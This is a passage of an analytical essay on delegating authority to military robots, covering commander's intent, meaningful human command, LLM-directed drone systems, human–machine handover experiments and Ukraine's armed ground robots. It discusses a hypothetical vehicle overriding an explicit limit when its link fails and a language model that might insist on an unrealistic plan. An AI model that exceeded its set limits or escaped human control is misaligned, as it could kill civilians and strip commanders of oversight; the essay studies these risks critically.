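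Part of the problem is how commanders write their intent. In an analysis of 97 intent statements from 1993, lengths ranged from 21 to 484 words, and many statements did not follow the army's own guidance on content. A 2007 experiment compared statements that prescribed a course of action with statements that listed priorities, such as how to weigh risk against cost. The statements that listed priorities led to better shared interpretation and more adaptability. A ranked list of priorities is also much easier to put into software than a commander's vision of a battle.

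The remaining difficulty is that commanders leave part of their intent unstated. Officers interpret orders using expectations and values absorbed over a career, which researchers call implicit intent. Holder did not expect robots to make much use of it in the near term, so people would have to spell out the relevant parts as rules. The robot saves no work if writing those rules takes longer than doing the job by hand.

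### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues want armies to extend mission command to machines anyway. They call this "meaningful human command" and propose it to replace "meaningful human control", a popular phrase for the role humans must play if autonomous weapons are to be used responsibly. Definitions of meaningful human control vary, but they usually call for a trained and informed operator, a way to intervene in time, a well-tested and predictable system, and accountability throughout the system's life. Hepworth and colleagues reduce this to a supervisory relationship, in which an operator directly oversees the system and can step in.

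They think such supervision fails in war. It needs a steady radio link, which an enemy will jam. It also slows decisions to human speed, which removes much of the reason for building an autonomous system. Armies also don't supervise their own people this way. A colonel remains responsible for the mission without watching every move a lieutenant makes.

These objections are strongest against constant supervision. Testing and accountability don't require a radio link, and a commander who sets limits on time, place and target before a mission also exercises a kind of control. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much a machine may decide between contacts with its commander.

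The comparison with a lieutenant is weak on accountability. Hepworth and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons create no gap in responsibility, because a chain of human decisions always leads to their deployment. But a lieutenant who orders an unlawful attack can stand trial. If a vehicle takes the lieutenant's place, the blame has to fall on a commander who may not have foreseen the attack, or on the engineers. Hepworth and colleagues also hold the unit as a whole partly accountable, although a court cannot imprison a unit.

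To show that mission command suits machines, the paper revises an assessment that Robert Bunker made in 2020 for the Association of the United States Army.

| Principle of mission command | Can a machine meet it? Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | In some contexts | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Acting on the commander's intent | In some contexts | Yes |
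| Following mission orders | In some contexts | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | In some contexts | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

Both assessments rule out mutual trust because the machine cannot trust anyone. Hepworth and colleagues think one-way confidence may be enough if the machine is reliable and people keep overseeing it. They also warn that confidence can rest on a misreading. In their example, a supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its programming gives extra weight to familiar data, and the soldiers decide that it has grown fond of the sergeant.

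The four upgrades to "yes" have weaker support. They rest on a general appeal to recent advances in AI and on a fictional mission in which the vehicle is written to interpret its orders well. On shared understanding, the paper points out that researchers have measured only how well people understand machines. Nobody has yet defined what it would mean for the machine to understand its part.

### An evacuation with a five per cent limit

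The fictional mission is still useful because it shows in detail what delegation by intent might look like. A munition hits an armoured vehicle and leaves a soldier unconscious and needing immediate surgery. Enemy air defences rule out air evacuation. The commander entrusts the casualty to an uncrewed ground vehicle, which proposes three routes.

- The fastest crosses open ground, where the enemy is most likely to spot the vehicle.
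- The second runs off-road under trees, with a moderate risk of detection and a chance of fallen branches and other obstacles.
- The third is well hidden but steep, narrow and slow, and could exhaust the vehicle's energy.

The commander picks the second option and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. If its exposure rises above the normal limits, it must report at once. If leaving the planned route adds more than 5% to the expected travel time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do. The vehicle repeats back the mission, the route and the main limits, as a human subordinate would.

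On the way, the vehicle's tracks raise more dust than expected. The vehicle slows down to stay hidden, which adds 2–3% to the journey time, and sends the commander a short message. The commander agrees. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour that keeps the vehicle under cover would add 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without waiting for an answer. The commander receives the news when the vehicle is partway round, and approves.

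On a one-hour journey, the 5% limit would be three minutes, and the detour would add a little over four minutes. If the detour came on top of the earlier slowdown, the total delay would be between five and six minutes, or 9–10%. A vehicle that applied the limit to each change separately could make one 4% detour after another without ever having to report.

The word "notify" is also ambiguous. A lieutenant might take it to mean "go ahead, but tell me". Hepworth and colleagues treat "notify" as a limit on the vehicle's authority, since they describe the detour as originally unapproved. So even an order that four specialists invented to illustrate clear intent can be read two ways, much like "delay" in Shattuck's experiment.

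The vehicle has more freedom to act when its radio fails. That makes sense here because the casualty could die if the vehicle waited beside the tree, and a human driver would probably have taken the detour too.

### Turning the order into data

Someone has to encode such an order before a computer can follow it. Hepworth and colleagues suggest using an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and the relationships between them. Hepworth, Baxter and Abbass had already built one for mixed teams of people and machines (*Onto4MAT*, 2022). They based it on swarm shepherding, in which one agent steers a group much as a dog moves sheep. Onto4MAT is meant to give people and machines a shared vocabulary, so that the machine can explain itself as well as take orders.

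An encoding of the evacuation order might contain entries like these:

- **Roles:** the commander sets the purpose and the limits, and the vehicle chooses the path.
- **Actions:** drive to a point, change speed, send a message. The vehicle can combine these into a larger activity, such as a detour.
- **Effect:** the casualty reaches the surgeons alive.
- **Constraints:** moderate exposure at most, and no more than 5% extra time without a report.
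- **Justification:** the vehicle took the detour because a tree blocked the track and the open route was too exposed.

With the last entry, the commander can check the reason for a decision as well as the decision.

The planning problem is then easy to state. Let *E*(*r*) be the exposure on route *r*, *T*(*r*) the travel time, and *T*₀ the time the commander expected. The vehicle should

> choose the route with the smallest *E*(*r*) for which *T*(*r*) ≤ 1.05 *T*₀

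Before the tree fell, at least one concealed route met the time limit. Now none does, and a planner that only follows rules would report no solution. The commander's purpose determines which limit to relax. The vehicle relaxes the time limit because the commander ranked concealment above speed.

A ranking is not quite enough, though. Once the time limit no longer applies, a program that always puts concealment first would take a two-hour detour for slightly more cover, even if the casualty died on the way. The commander would also have to specify how much extra exposure is acceptable to save a minute, or a time after which survival outweighs everything else. A medic riding along would work this out from the casualty's pulse, but the program can account for it only if someone thought to include it beforehand or the software can infer it.

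### Signing beforehand

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt brought the phrase "meaningful human command" into this debate. Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) proposes a stricter approach, "advance control directives", in which a commander authorises in advance what a system may do during a stated period when nobody can intervene. This may be because the radio is down, events move too fast for a person to follow, or they move so slowly that the person stops paying attention, as when an underwater drone crosses empty ocean for weeks.

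Most of the work happens before the commander signs. The commander would practise with the system in simulation. Engineers would slow down a fast system so the commander could think through each decision, and speed up a slow one so the commander stayed alert. Devitt also expects commanders to learn how the software reaches its conclusions, when it halts and how to interpret its measures of confidence. A commander who signs with only partial information would not be fully responsible for what follows. The same worry applies to operators who click through the acceptance screens in Arkin's responsibility advisor.

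Devitt's model is the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. Devitt acknowledges that after more than 40 years, a good deal of evidence suggests these directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and few conversations are detailed enough to cover what actually happens. War is at least as hard to predict. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions they can plan for, and that the machine's side of the agreement will not change.

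That reply works for a simple program with a short list of permitted actions, but not for the evacuation vehicle, which was useful precisely because it went past its limit. Under a strict directive, the vehicle could have taken the detour only if the commander had already signed for something like "up to 10% extra time if you cannot reach me". The two versions of meaningful human command therefore conflict, because one requires the commander to foresee more and the other requires the machine to interpret more.

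The medical comparison is also flawed because a care directive guides a relative or doctor at the bedside who can see the patient, and an armed robot out of contact has no such person beside it. Patients also sign for themselves, while a commander would be accepting risks on behalf of strangers in the target area.

How much this matters depends on what the directive permits. The captain at the bridge could easily sign a directive that allows the robot, if it loses contact, to keep watching and to move to recover the signal, but not to fire. A directive to attack armoured vehicles for the next six hours would require the captain to think about crews that surrender, refugees who shelter behind a parked tank, and the division's own vehicles arriving early.

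### Language models that carry out orders

Software that interprets orders now exists. On 18 February 2026, the California start-up Scout AI (2026) released a film of its Fury system directing a ground vehicle and several drones from an order in ordinary language. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes earlier field experiments with robot swarms in which a human commander turned objectives into a mission plan and a human operator turned the plan into tactics. Fury does both jobs, although the commander still approves the plan.

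The commander enters an objective into Fury, and a language model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) drafts a plan. Once the plan is approved, the model assigns tasks in plain language to models of about 10 billion parameters on the vehicle and the drones. These smaller models command the existing driving and flight software. Fury changes the tasks as reports come in. According to New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones*, it can also read the technical documentation of an unfamiliar machine and work out how to instruct it.

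In the demonstration, the ground vehicle drove to a waypoint and released its drones. One of them found the target, an unarmed truck, and another part of the system redirected the rest. A drone then flew into the truck and detonated. TechSpot reports that this happened without real-time human intervention, while Scout AI says a human operator stayed in the loop to supervise. Both accounts can be true if the commander approved the plan and then watched. Whether the Pentagon would call the weapon semi-autonomous depends on whether the commander selected that particular truck or left the software to decide which vehicle fitted a description.

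An instruction to destroy a truck is a task, although Scout AI calls the commander's input "mission intent". The system had to work out how to carry out the task, which is impressive and puts it at about the fourth or fifth of Holder's types. It did not have to decide whether destroying the truck was a good idea. The company could test that by telling Fury that the commander needs a certain bridge on Thursday, parking the truck in the middle of the bridge, and seeing whether the plan changes.

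Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the West Point experiment with cadets, thinks the United States has to pursue such systems to stay competitive. But he doubts anyone can easily verify that they behave reliably and securely, TechSpot reports. Scout AI estimated that Fury needed at least another year of development. The company plans to use it first for supplies and later for autonomous weapons, according to OODA Loop.

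Larger organisations are moving the same way. General Dynamics Land Systems, which makes the Abrams tank, agreed in October to explore spoken-language control of combat vehicles (Singsit, *GDLS and Primordial Labs partner on natural language vehicle control*, 2026). In November the Pentagon announced progress on software that lets one operator direct a mixed drone fleet, and promised to publish the results of its industry competition after the competition ends (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026).

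Language models weaken one of the older objections to giving machines the commander's intent. Scout AI's technology chief, Collin Otis, compares training Fury to training recruits, who arrive at 18 with a general intelligence that the army can build on. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing may well infer, without a written rule, that a commander who wants townspeople to leave safely would not want shells landing on the road they are using. Its training would not cover the particular commander's habits, but familiarity with the commander gave captains no significant advantage in Shattuck's experiment.

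Shattuck's method would also be a good way to test whether a model understands a commander's intent. ARMOR 2025 and WARBENCH examine how well models handle doctrine and military decisions. To examine intent, researchers could give a model a battalion's orders and the same kind of situation reports Shattuck used, mix its responses with those of real captains, and ask the battalion commander to judge them without knowing which were which. The baseline would be the 17 out of 32 that the captains scored in Shattuck's study. The researchers should also look at how serious the failures are, because a captain who misunderstands the intent usually does something unremarkable, but a model may not. New Atlas raises the possibility of a system that invents a plan detached from reality and insists on carrying it out.

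### From choosing a route to opening fire

Supporters of machine command can point out that armies already send young lieutenants out of radio contact, with lethal weapons and only a paragraph describing the commander's intent. If a machine can interpret that paragraph as well as they do, refusing to rely on it has a downside. Without the machine, soldiers in the evacuation story would have had to leave the fight and carry the casualty through enemy fire.

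But success with routes is weak evidence that a machine can be trusted to decide when to shoot. The commander heard about the detour while the vehicle could still turn back, but a commander can't recall a shot. Stopping at the tree also endangered the casualty, whereas a robot that holds its fire usually harms no one, unless the enemy is attacking people it could have protected. And if a weapon gained authority whenever its radio failed, as the evacuation vehicle did, an enemy with a jammer could control when it was free to fire.

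Using force also calls for many more inferences. Holder lists the priority of each target, the likely collateral damage, whether to capture or kill, and the effect on the local population's loyalties. In 2017 he didn't expect the Army to give robots the authority to use force in the near term.

Suppose the robot on the far bank of the river loses contact at night and sees two people under the bridge with tools. The commander's intent is to keep the bridge intact. The card's instruction is to detain anyone who tampers with the bridge, which a robot with a cannon can't do. A captain would realize that the two could be saboteurs, or municipal workers tightening bolts before half the town crosses in the morning, and would send a patrol to ask. The robot can watch, make a noise or shoot. If its software scores each option by the chance that the bridge survives, shooting may score highest.

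Here the commander's purpose favours using force and the rules restrict it. For a human subordinate the rules clearly come first, since mission command gives latitude only within the rules of engagement. Hepworth and colleagues agree that machines must stay within legal and ethical guardrails, yet the vehicle in their story shows initiative by overriding an explicit limit for the sake of the mission. If the 200 metres around the clinic were in the same list of constraints as the 5% of travel time, the vehicle could override that too by the same reasoning. Engineers would have to keep the two kinds of limit separate, so that software can relax the commander's preferences but not the rules on force.

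The opposite conflict, in which the rules allow a shot that would spoil the plan, is much safer to delegate. A robot could use its interpretation of the intent only as a reason to hold fire, for example while an enemy vehicle is still on the bridge. But a misinterpretation could still get people killed. Soldiers pinned down at the near end of the bridge would want the gun on the far bank to fire, even if the wreck blocked Thursday's crossing. A robot that took "keep the bridge open" too literally would hold fire and leave them pinned down.

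## Handing decisions back and forth during a mission

Re-delegation means changing a machine's authority during a mission. For example, a captain might let a robot choose its own targets in an empty valley, withdraw that authority when refugees enter, and restore it once they leave. TNO, a Dutch research organisation whose clients include the Ministry of Defence, has studied such handovers in detail, often through experiments about hospital beds rather than weapons.

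### Making a decision and carrying it out

In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues propose that people make every moral decision, meaning any decision that affects values such as life, safety or privacy. Machines may carry out moral decisions only after people have made them.

A guided torpedo fits this principle because someone chose the target before launch. A smart sea mine, which explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain type of ship, is a harder case because a person has chosen the type but not the individual ship. An uncrewed boat ordered to neutralise any contact it classifies as a threat decides even more itself. Van Diggelen and colleagues concede that they can't draw a clear line between these cases. Experts have to judge how much freedom a machine has in interpreting its orders.

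Taken literally, the principle is stricter than they seem to intend. It rules out any autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision, yet they count driving among the tasks a machine can do alone. Driving can affect that outcome, as with the smooth lane behind the houses, so a captain who wants to keep the moral decisions would also have to keep some control over the route.

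People can exercise control in advance, when they have time to think but must guess at the circumstances, or at the moment the moral problem arises, when they can know the circumstances but may have only seconds. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend settling as much as possible beforehand and keeping the ability to make late changes.

Team design patterns can describe the options for handing over decisions. They are reusable diagrams that show who does what and when a task changes hands. *Allocation of moral decision-making in human-agent teams* applied them to moral decisions in 2020. For example, a surveillance drone may come across civilians. An operator could watch the drone and take over when civilians appear, then weigh a thorough search against their privacy. Before take-off, the operator could instead forbid the drone from flying low over civilians. The drone could also have software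 that recognises a morally sensitive situation and calls the operator, who then decides.

The setting can also determine how much a machine may do on its own. The Dutch naval gun Goalkeeper can fire by itself, but crews use that mode only in open water against fast incoming missiles. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest that armies might similarly allow armed land robots on open battlefields and ban them in towns. A ground robot can drive from an open battlefield into a town within minutes, so its authority may have to change on the way.

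Eight soldiers teamed up with unarmed, dog-shaped robots in virtual reality, walking on a treadmill through a town where a block of flats had exploded. Several soldiers wanted control over the robots without having to approve every action. They felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. They also found it hard to tell whether a robot in front of them was their own or the enemy's.

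### Sharing patients with a machine

TNO's triage experiments compare ways of dividing decisions between people and software. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, asked seven health professionals to assign fictitious patients to intensive care, a hospital ward or treatment at home during a pandemic. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited. Each round had 16 patients. The professionals first worked alone, then with software in three roles.

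Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (*Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, 2025) repeated the task with 21 people who had no medical background. They ran the experiment in February 2021, when Dutch hospitals feared they would have to ration care.

| Who decides | Seven health professionals | 21 lay participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person, with advice from the software | Felt responsible and in control | Followed the ethical guidelines more often than when working alone |
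| Person and software divide the patients | Found it faster, but five had trouble keeping an overview | Followed the guidelines most often |
| The software, using values the person stated beforehand | Disliked being unable to overrule it | Did not follow the guidelines significantly more often than when working alone |

The two arrangements in which people still decided about patients had the most survivors. But people who have the final say do not necessarily think for themselves. Many of the professionals changed their decision when the advice differed from their own view. One said that "all those other doctors probably know best", although the advice came from the answers of ten non-experts. In a related thesis, *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, participants failed to correct for a biased adviser.

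When the work was divided, every bed the software gave to a patient left fewer for the professional's own patients, so several professionals felt they had to watch the software's half of the work as well as their own. A gunner who takes over from a robot likewise needs to know what it has already done, because it may have used half its ammunition or given away its position.

The lay participants reported about the same level of control in all arrangements, even when the software decided everything. Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect that one of their questions measured satisfaction with the outcome instead of control. An army that asks its operators whether they feel in control could also measure their satisfaction by mistake.

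Some participants also changed their strategy during the task, sending a very sick but fairly fit patient to the ward, against the guidelines, to save an intensive care bed for someone worse off later. The software, which used simple rules, could not follow such a change. Current AI might well do better, but any machine still working from instructions that its human partner has abandoned will have the same problem.

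### Letting the machine decide who decides

In dynamic task allocation, software assigns each decision either to itself or to a person, who can overrule the assignment. *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) reports a test of this with 72 people in a simulated burning office building. Participants supervised two firefighting robots in separate tasks. Each robot scored every decision from 0 to 6 for moral sensitivity and passed the decision to the participant if the score exceeded a threshold.

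The researchers built the scores from the views of Rotterdam firefighters and 1,153 data points from a survey of 54 people. For sending a firefighter in to rescue a critically injured victim, the formula was:

> score = 6.47 − 0.05 × minutes until the building may collapse − 1.91 if the temperature is below the safety limit − 0.48 if the victim is near the source of the fire

If the building is too hot, the victim is far from the source and 45 minutes remain, the score is 6.47 − 2.25 = 4.22. The more cautious robot, with a threshold of 3.5, would hand over the decision, while the more autonomous one, with a threshold of 5.0, would keep it. With 20 minutes left, the score rises to 5.47 and both would hand it over. The survey found that people became uncomfortable with a machine deciding when the score reached about 4.2.

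Participants considered the cautious robot more ethical and agreed more with how it divided the decisions, but they rated the two robots about equally competent. They took back more decisions when the robot listed the possible consequences of each option than when it showed how it had calculated the score or gave no further explanation. With the more autonomous robot, this difference grew as decisions became more sensitive. To apply this result, a gunner's screen could display "people may be behind this wall" as well as "confidence 91%".

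The cautious robot handed over 71% of decisions and the other robot handed over 19%, but only 53% of participants noticed a difference between them. In combat, an operator who doesn't know how much the machine is deciding can't tell when to step in. The tactical director near Karbala in 2003 seems to have made that kind of mistake.

### Calling a play

A football coach can call a play by name because the players have already learned what it involves. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, apply this idea to machines and describe a prototype for planning drone missions. The operator and the machine need a shared, hierarchical model of the task. At the bridge, a play called "watch the road" might consist of driving to the rise, scanning and reporting. Driving to the rise would include choosing a covered route and stopping below the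 crest. The operator could call the whole play, change one detail such as the direction of the scan, or take over a single step.

Using plays saves a soldier's attention, which may be limited. In an example from Young and Kott, a platoon leaves three to five small robots to guard a building it has cleared while the soldier controlling them is still fighting elsewhere. That soldier could start a play for the whole group and later give one robot a different task, without directing the others step by step.

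*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) tested the approach in a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants led up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents, which switched unpredictably between attack and defence. Participants won more often and finished sooner when they could use plays. They did best when they could combine plays with manual control, although this slightly increased their workload. In a third experiment, the flexible interfaces improved performance with four robots but not with eight. Plays may therefore let one soldier supervise several robots, but the experiments don't support increasing the number indefinitely.

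A play can also include a decision to use force that the operator overlooks. If "guard the crossing" includes firing at approaching vehicles, an operator in a hurry may delegate more than they intended. Designers could leave weapon authority out of every play, so that someone has to grant it separately.

*Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) suggests something similar for uncrewed naval boats. Routine manoeuvres happen automatically, and the operator can reverse them afterwards. Dangerous or escalatory actions need human approval, and designers can lock an action to that setting so that nobody can switch it to automatic during the mission. Four naval experts helped develop the concept, and two of them judged the final version. The researchers acknowledge that switching between settings may leave operators unsure who is in control.

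The design has a loophole, however, because it counts an action as "human-approved" if the operator approves it or if a visible countdown runs out. A countdown makes sense when a boat needs to avoid a collision, but for gunfire it would treat an operator's silence as consent, when the operator may be silent because of a dead radio or a wound.

### What can trigger a change

The commander may change a robot's authority because the mission or the rules of engagement have changed. The operator may change it because of something on the screen, which the operator will often see before the commander does. Other triggers can change the robot's authority without either of them acting.

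The machine can react to its own uncertainty, for example when its confidence falls below a set level or its two cameras give conflicting readings. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons contained a rule of this kind, which required a weapon to seek further input or stop if it could not complete an engagement as its operator intended (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*).

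A boundary may be a line on the map, a set time or a number of rounds. The robot can apply it without interpreting the scene, though a line on the map requires it to locate itself and its target. If its estimate of their distance from a clinic could be off by 20 metres, it should treat a 200-metre limit as 220 metres.

A lost link is the most awkward trigger for a handover because the robot can't receive instructions, so its commander has to choose default behavior before it leaves. A sensible default for movement might be to return to the last place with a signal. The safest default for civilians is to hold fire, even on targets the gunner selected before the link failed, because the scene may have changed since.

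A prudent design would let any of these triggers reduce a robot's authority to fire but allow only a person to increase it. A false alarm could then stop the robot from firing but couldn't cause it to fire. Stopping can still endanger soldiers who depend on the gun, and an enemy who learned that the robot stops firing near buses might use one as cover. The captain therefore needs a quick way to restore the robot's authority after checking the scene.

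### One morning at the bridge

In this hypothetical mission, a captain sends an armed robot across a river to a rise on the far bank. Each row of the table applies until the next event.

| Time | Event | Who may move the robot | Who may classify | Who may fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06.00 | The robot sets off | The robot, on a route the captain has approved | The robot, and the gunner checks | Nobody; the weapon is locked |
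| 06.40 | It reaches the rise | The robot, within 50 metres of its post | The robot suggests a class and the gunner identifies the target | The gunner, one target at a time |
| 07.10 | The captain confirms that Northern Brigade vehicles are entering an open field | The robot, within 50 metres of its post | The robot, for vehicles in that field only | The robot, in that field until 07.20; the gunner can stop it |
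| 07.14 | People on foot appear at the edge of the field | The gunner | The gunner | The gunner, with the captain's permission for each shot |
| 07.16 | The link fails | The robot, back to the last place with a signal | The robot, only to avoid obstacles and keep a record | Nobody |
| 07.19 | The link returns | The gunner | The gunner, after reviewing the record | The gunner, with the captain's permission for each shot |

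In US terms, the robot is a semi-autonomous weapon at 06.40 and an operator-supervised autonomous weapon at 07.10. The only difference is that by 07.10 the captain has permitted it to select targets of one class, in one field, for ten minutes.

At 07.14 the robot's camera may detect the people, but the captain shouldn't rely on it. A sentry at the bridge could report them, and the gunner could press stop. If all three missed them, the robot's permission would still end at 07.20, but the robot might already have fired at 07.15. The captain therefore needs a good reason to believe the field is empty before granting permission.

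When the link returns at 07.19, the permission from 07.10 does not come back into force, even though it would still have a minute left. The captain gave it for a field without civilians, so somebody has to look at the field again and make a new decision.

The lost-link default leaves the company without the robot's fire for three minutes while enemy vehicles are nearby. A captain who can't accept that risk could cover the same stretch of road with a crewed gun. Letting the robot continue alone would keep its gun in action, but nobody could stop it from firing near the people on foot.

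### Eight seconds

An operator can't use authority that is handed over too late. Suppose a vehicle crosses a gap between two woods and is visible for 8 seconds. The robot asks the gunner for a decision as soon as it sees the vehicle. The picture takes 1 second to arrive, and the gunner takes 2 seconds to notice it and another 7 to understand what is happening. By then 10 seconds have passed and the vehicle is out of sight.

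> 1 + 2 + 7 = 10 seconds

The vehicle disappears 2 seconds before the gunner is ready to decide. If the gunner's decision takes another second to reach the robot and the gun needs 1 second to fire, the robot would have had to send its request 4 seconds before the vehicle appeared to fire in time.

If the robot requires the gunner's approval, it doesn't fire. If it instead fires after 5 seconds unless the gunner objects, the same gunner with the same information could hardly judge any of the shots. The gunner notices the picture after 3 seconds and needs another 7 to understand the scene. Since an order to stop takes 1 second to arrive, the gunner must send it by the fourth second, after looking for only 1 second.

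Having the operator press the button faster doesn't solve this. In the Geneva negotiations, the US delegation said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little, if any, judgement (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh). Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that such an operator can become a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a badly designed system.

A commander can gain time by placing the robot where it can see more of the road. At 36 km/h, the vehicle covers 80 metres in 8 seconds. If the robot could see 120 metres of road, the vehicle would be visible for 12 seconds, just enough for the decision and the shot. A sentry or drone behind the wood could also warn the gunner earlier.

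A gunner who has been following the road all morning might need only 1 second to notice the vehicle and 3 to understand the scene. The whole sequence, including the answer and the shot, would then take 7 seconds. But that gunner can't do much else, which undermines the plan to have one soldier supervise many robots. If two robots send requests at once and each scene takes 7 seconds to understand, the second decision comes after 17 seconds at the earliest.

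The handover screen should show what has changed, what the robot has already done and what will happen if the gunner does nothing. It also has to offer a manageable number of options. In *Don't blame me*, the number of available responses affected how accurately and quickly people decided, and how much moral responsibility they assigned to the human overseer.

### Knowing when to ask

A robot that decides when to call for help needs to recognise situations it can't handle. Low confidence is a useful sign, but the robot may be highly confident when it makes its worst mistakes. If it misidentifies a group of refugees as soldiers, a sensitivity score like the one in the firefighting experiment could be low because the calculation would omit the civilians. The robot would then keep a decision it should hand over.

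Requiring the robot to ask about everything also causes problems. The soldiers in TNO's virtual town objected to approving too many actions, and a tired operator may start agreeing automatically, repeating the automation bias seen with Patriot. Commanders can reduce the robot's need to judge its own limits by fixing some handovers in advance. For example, it could lose its authority to fire whenever it comes within sight of the village, regardless of its software's confidence level. This rule would cause unnecessary handovers when the village is empty.

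Developers could test whether a robot asks for a human decision when it should by adding civilians to recorded scenes and counting how often it fails to ask. They should report these failures, which could kill civilians in the field, separately from needless requests, which waste time.

### Old and conflicting orders

More than one person may have authority over a robot. Suppose the captain sends "fire in the field" at 10.01 and the gunner sends "hold fire" at 10.02. If the radio delays the captain's message until 10.03, a robot that obeys the latest message to arrive will start shooting after the gunner has told it not to.

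Numbering messages in the order people sent them would fix this case. But if the captain sends the order to fire at 10.03 without knowing about the gunner's order, the numbers won't help, because the captain's message is the later one. A safer rule is that "hold fire" stays in force until someone who knows the reason for it lifts it. Under this rule, a forgotten order could keep the gun from firing all day, so the captain's screen has to show who gave the order and why.

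The opposite danger is that a robot keeps its authority to fire after that authority should have ended. A captain may withdraw permission, but the message may never reach the robot. Engineers can deal with this by making each permission expire unless the operator's station keeps renewing it, so the robot needs only a working clock to stop on time.

The length of a permission is another compromise. If radio contact often drops for 4 seconds, a permission that lasts 2 seconds will keep expiring and disarming the robot. One that lasts 10 seconds will last through those gaps, but the robot may also remain armed for up to 10 seconds after the captain tries to stop it. In that time, a bus travelling at 36 km/h covers 100 metres. If a station renews the permission automatically, it could go on doing so after its operator has fallen asleep, so a person should also have to confirm the permission at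 longer intervals.

Young and Kott suggest that robots with unreliable radios should tell each other where they plan to patrol, in what order, and where and when they expect to regain contact. A captain could use the same information to set limits on a robot's authority. If the robot expects to be behind a hill from 07.30 to 07.45, its authority to fire could end at 07.30, while its authority to drive continues until it reaches the agreed meeting point. If it isn't there at 07.45, the captain knows where to start looking for it.

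## Ukraine's armed ground robots

Ukraine's army sends ground robots on about 800 missions a day, and soldiers still steer most of them by remote control. The Defence Ministry counted 25,143 missions in August 2026, more than three times January's 7,511, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*.

Most of these robots carry ammunition, food and water to forward positions or bring back the wounded. UNITED24 Media reports dozens of assaults by robots with gun turrets. The ministry counted 9,072 missions in March, including supply runs. Varenikova's New York Times report, *Killer robots are coming, and the battlefield will never look the same*, attributes over 9,000 missions in one month to robots with explosives, guns or rockets, probably because it counted every mission as armed. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026)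 predicts that the robots will matter most in supporting roles for the foreseeable future.

The robots are cheap and short-lived. Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) gives prices of $10,000 to $30,000, less than a twentieth of the US Army's price cap for its new commercial robot. Varenikova reports that most survive about 24 hours before the battery dies or the Russians find and destroy them. A commander who expects to lose the robot anyway can more easily accept the restraint that Arkin hoped for from machines.

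Nearly all the public detail about armed missions comes from the units that carried them out or the companies that built the robots. Both have reasons to advertise, since some units raise money from the public for their machines and President Volodymyr Zelensky hopes to sell Ukrainian systems abroad.

### NC13's record

The best-known of these units is NC13, the strike robot unit of the 3rd Army Corps. Its commander, Mykola Zinkevych (call sign Makar), described its history in Tucha's *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* (2026). He began the war as a driver-medic and later led assault groups on foot. In May 2024 his battalion commander moved him to ground robots, which he used for supply and evacuation until summer 2025. NC13 now only attacks and defends, and a separate unit hauls supplies.

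NC13 says that in nine months it carried out more than 60 assaults and special operations, 103 sabotage missions behind Russian lines and over 400 strikes. It also claims to have saved 6,000 lives, which Zinkevych explains is the number of soldiers it did not have to send. Destroying a dugout, for example, might take up to eight soldiers on foot, and NC13 sends two explosive robots instead. Most of those soldiers would presumably have survived, so the figure measures soldiers kept out of danger, not deaths prevented. It is also hard to reproduce, because eight soldiers for each of 400 strikes makes 3,200. The rest must come from larger assaults or a more generous way of counting.

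In autumn 2026 the unit took part in Operation Vivaldi, an offensive around Lyman. According to Tucha, Ukrainian troops retook 176 square kilometres and captured at least 250 Russians in the operation. *New Vivaldi tactic* (Mukhina, 2026) describes robots that each carried two grenade launchers, fired them at Russian positions, then drove into the shelters and exploded. NC13 also dropped explosive robots from large bomber drones.

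Driving and attacking are harder to separate with an explosive robot of this kind than with a machine-gun robot, where one person can steer while another decides whether to fire. Steering the explosive robot into the dugout is most of the attack, so whoever controls the last few metres largely controls who dies.

### Who did what in four operations

People have driven Ukraine's ground robots since the early experiments. The military analyst Ryan (2026) notes in *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* that an attack near Lyptsi in December 2024 used dozens of ground robots and small aerial drones but still needed human operators. *Russian men v Ukrainian robots* describes a platoon-sized assault by the Khartiia brigade in which soldiers a few kilometres back steered the robots with joysticks while a commander watched the whole field through a drone's camera.

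| Operation | Who drove | Who identified the enemy | Who fired | Link | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-gun robot holds a crossroads for 45 days, 2025 | An operator about 10 km away | Crews watching drone video; the person who confirmed each threat is unknown | The operator | Radio | Batteries and ammunition ran down |
| Explosive robots attack a dugout and two Russians surrender, 2025 | Remote operators | The position was already known; a drone camera showed the surrender | Operators of ground robots and aerial drones | Not reported | Nothing reported |
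| Two gun robots and three aerial drones kill five Russians near Dobropillya, 2026 | Remote operators | Not reported | The operators | Probably Starlink | Nothing reported |
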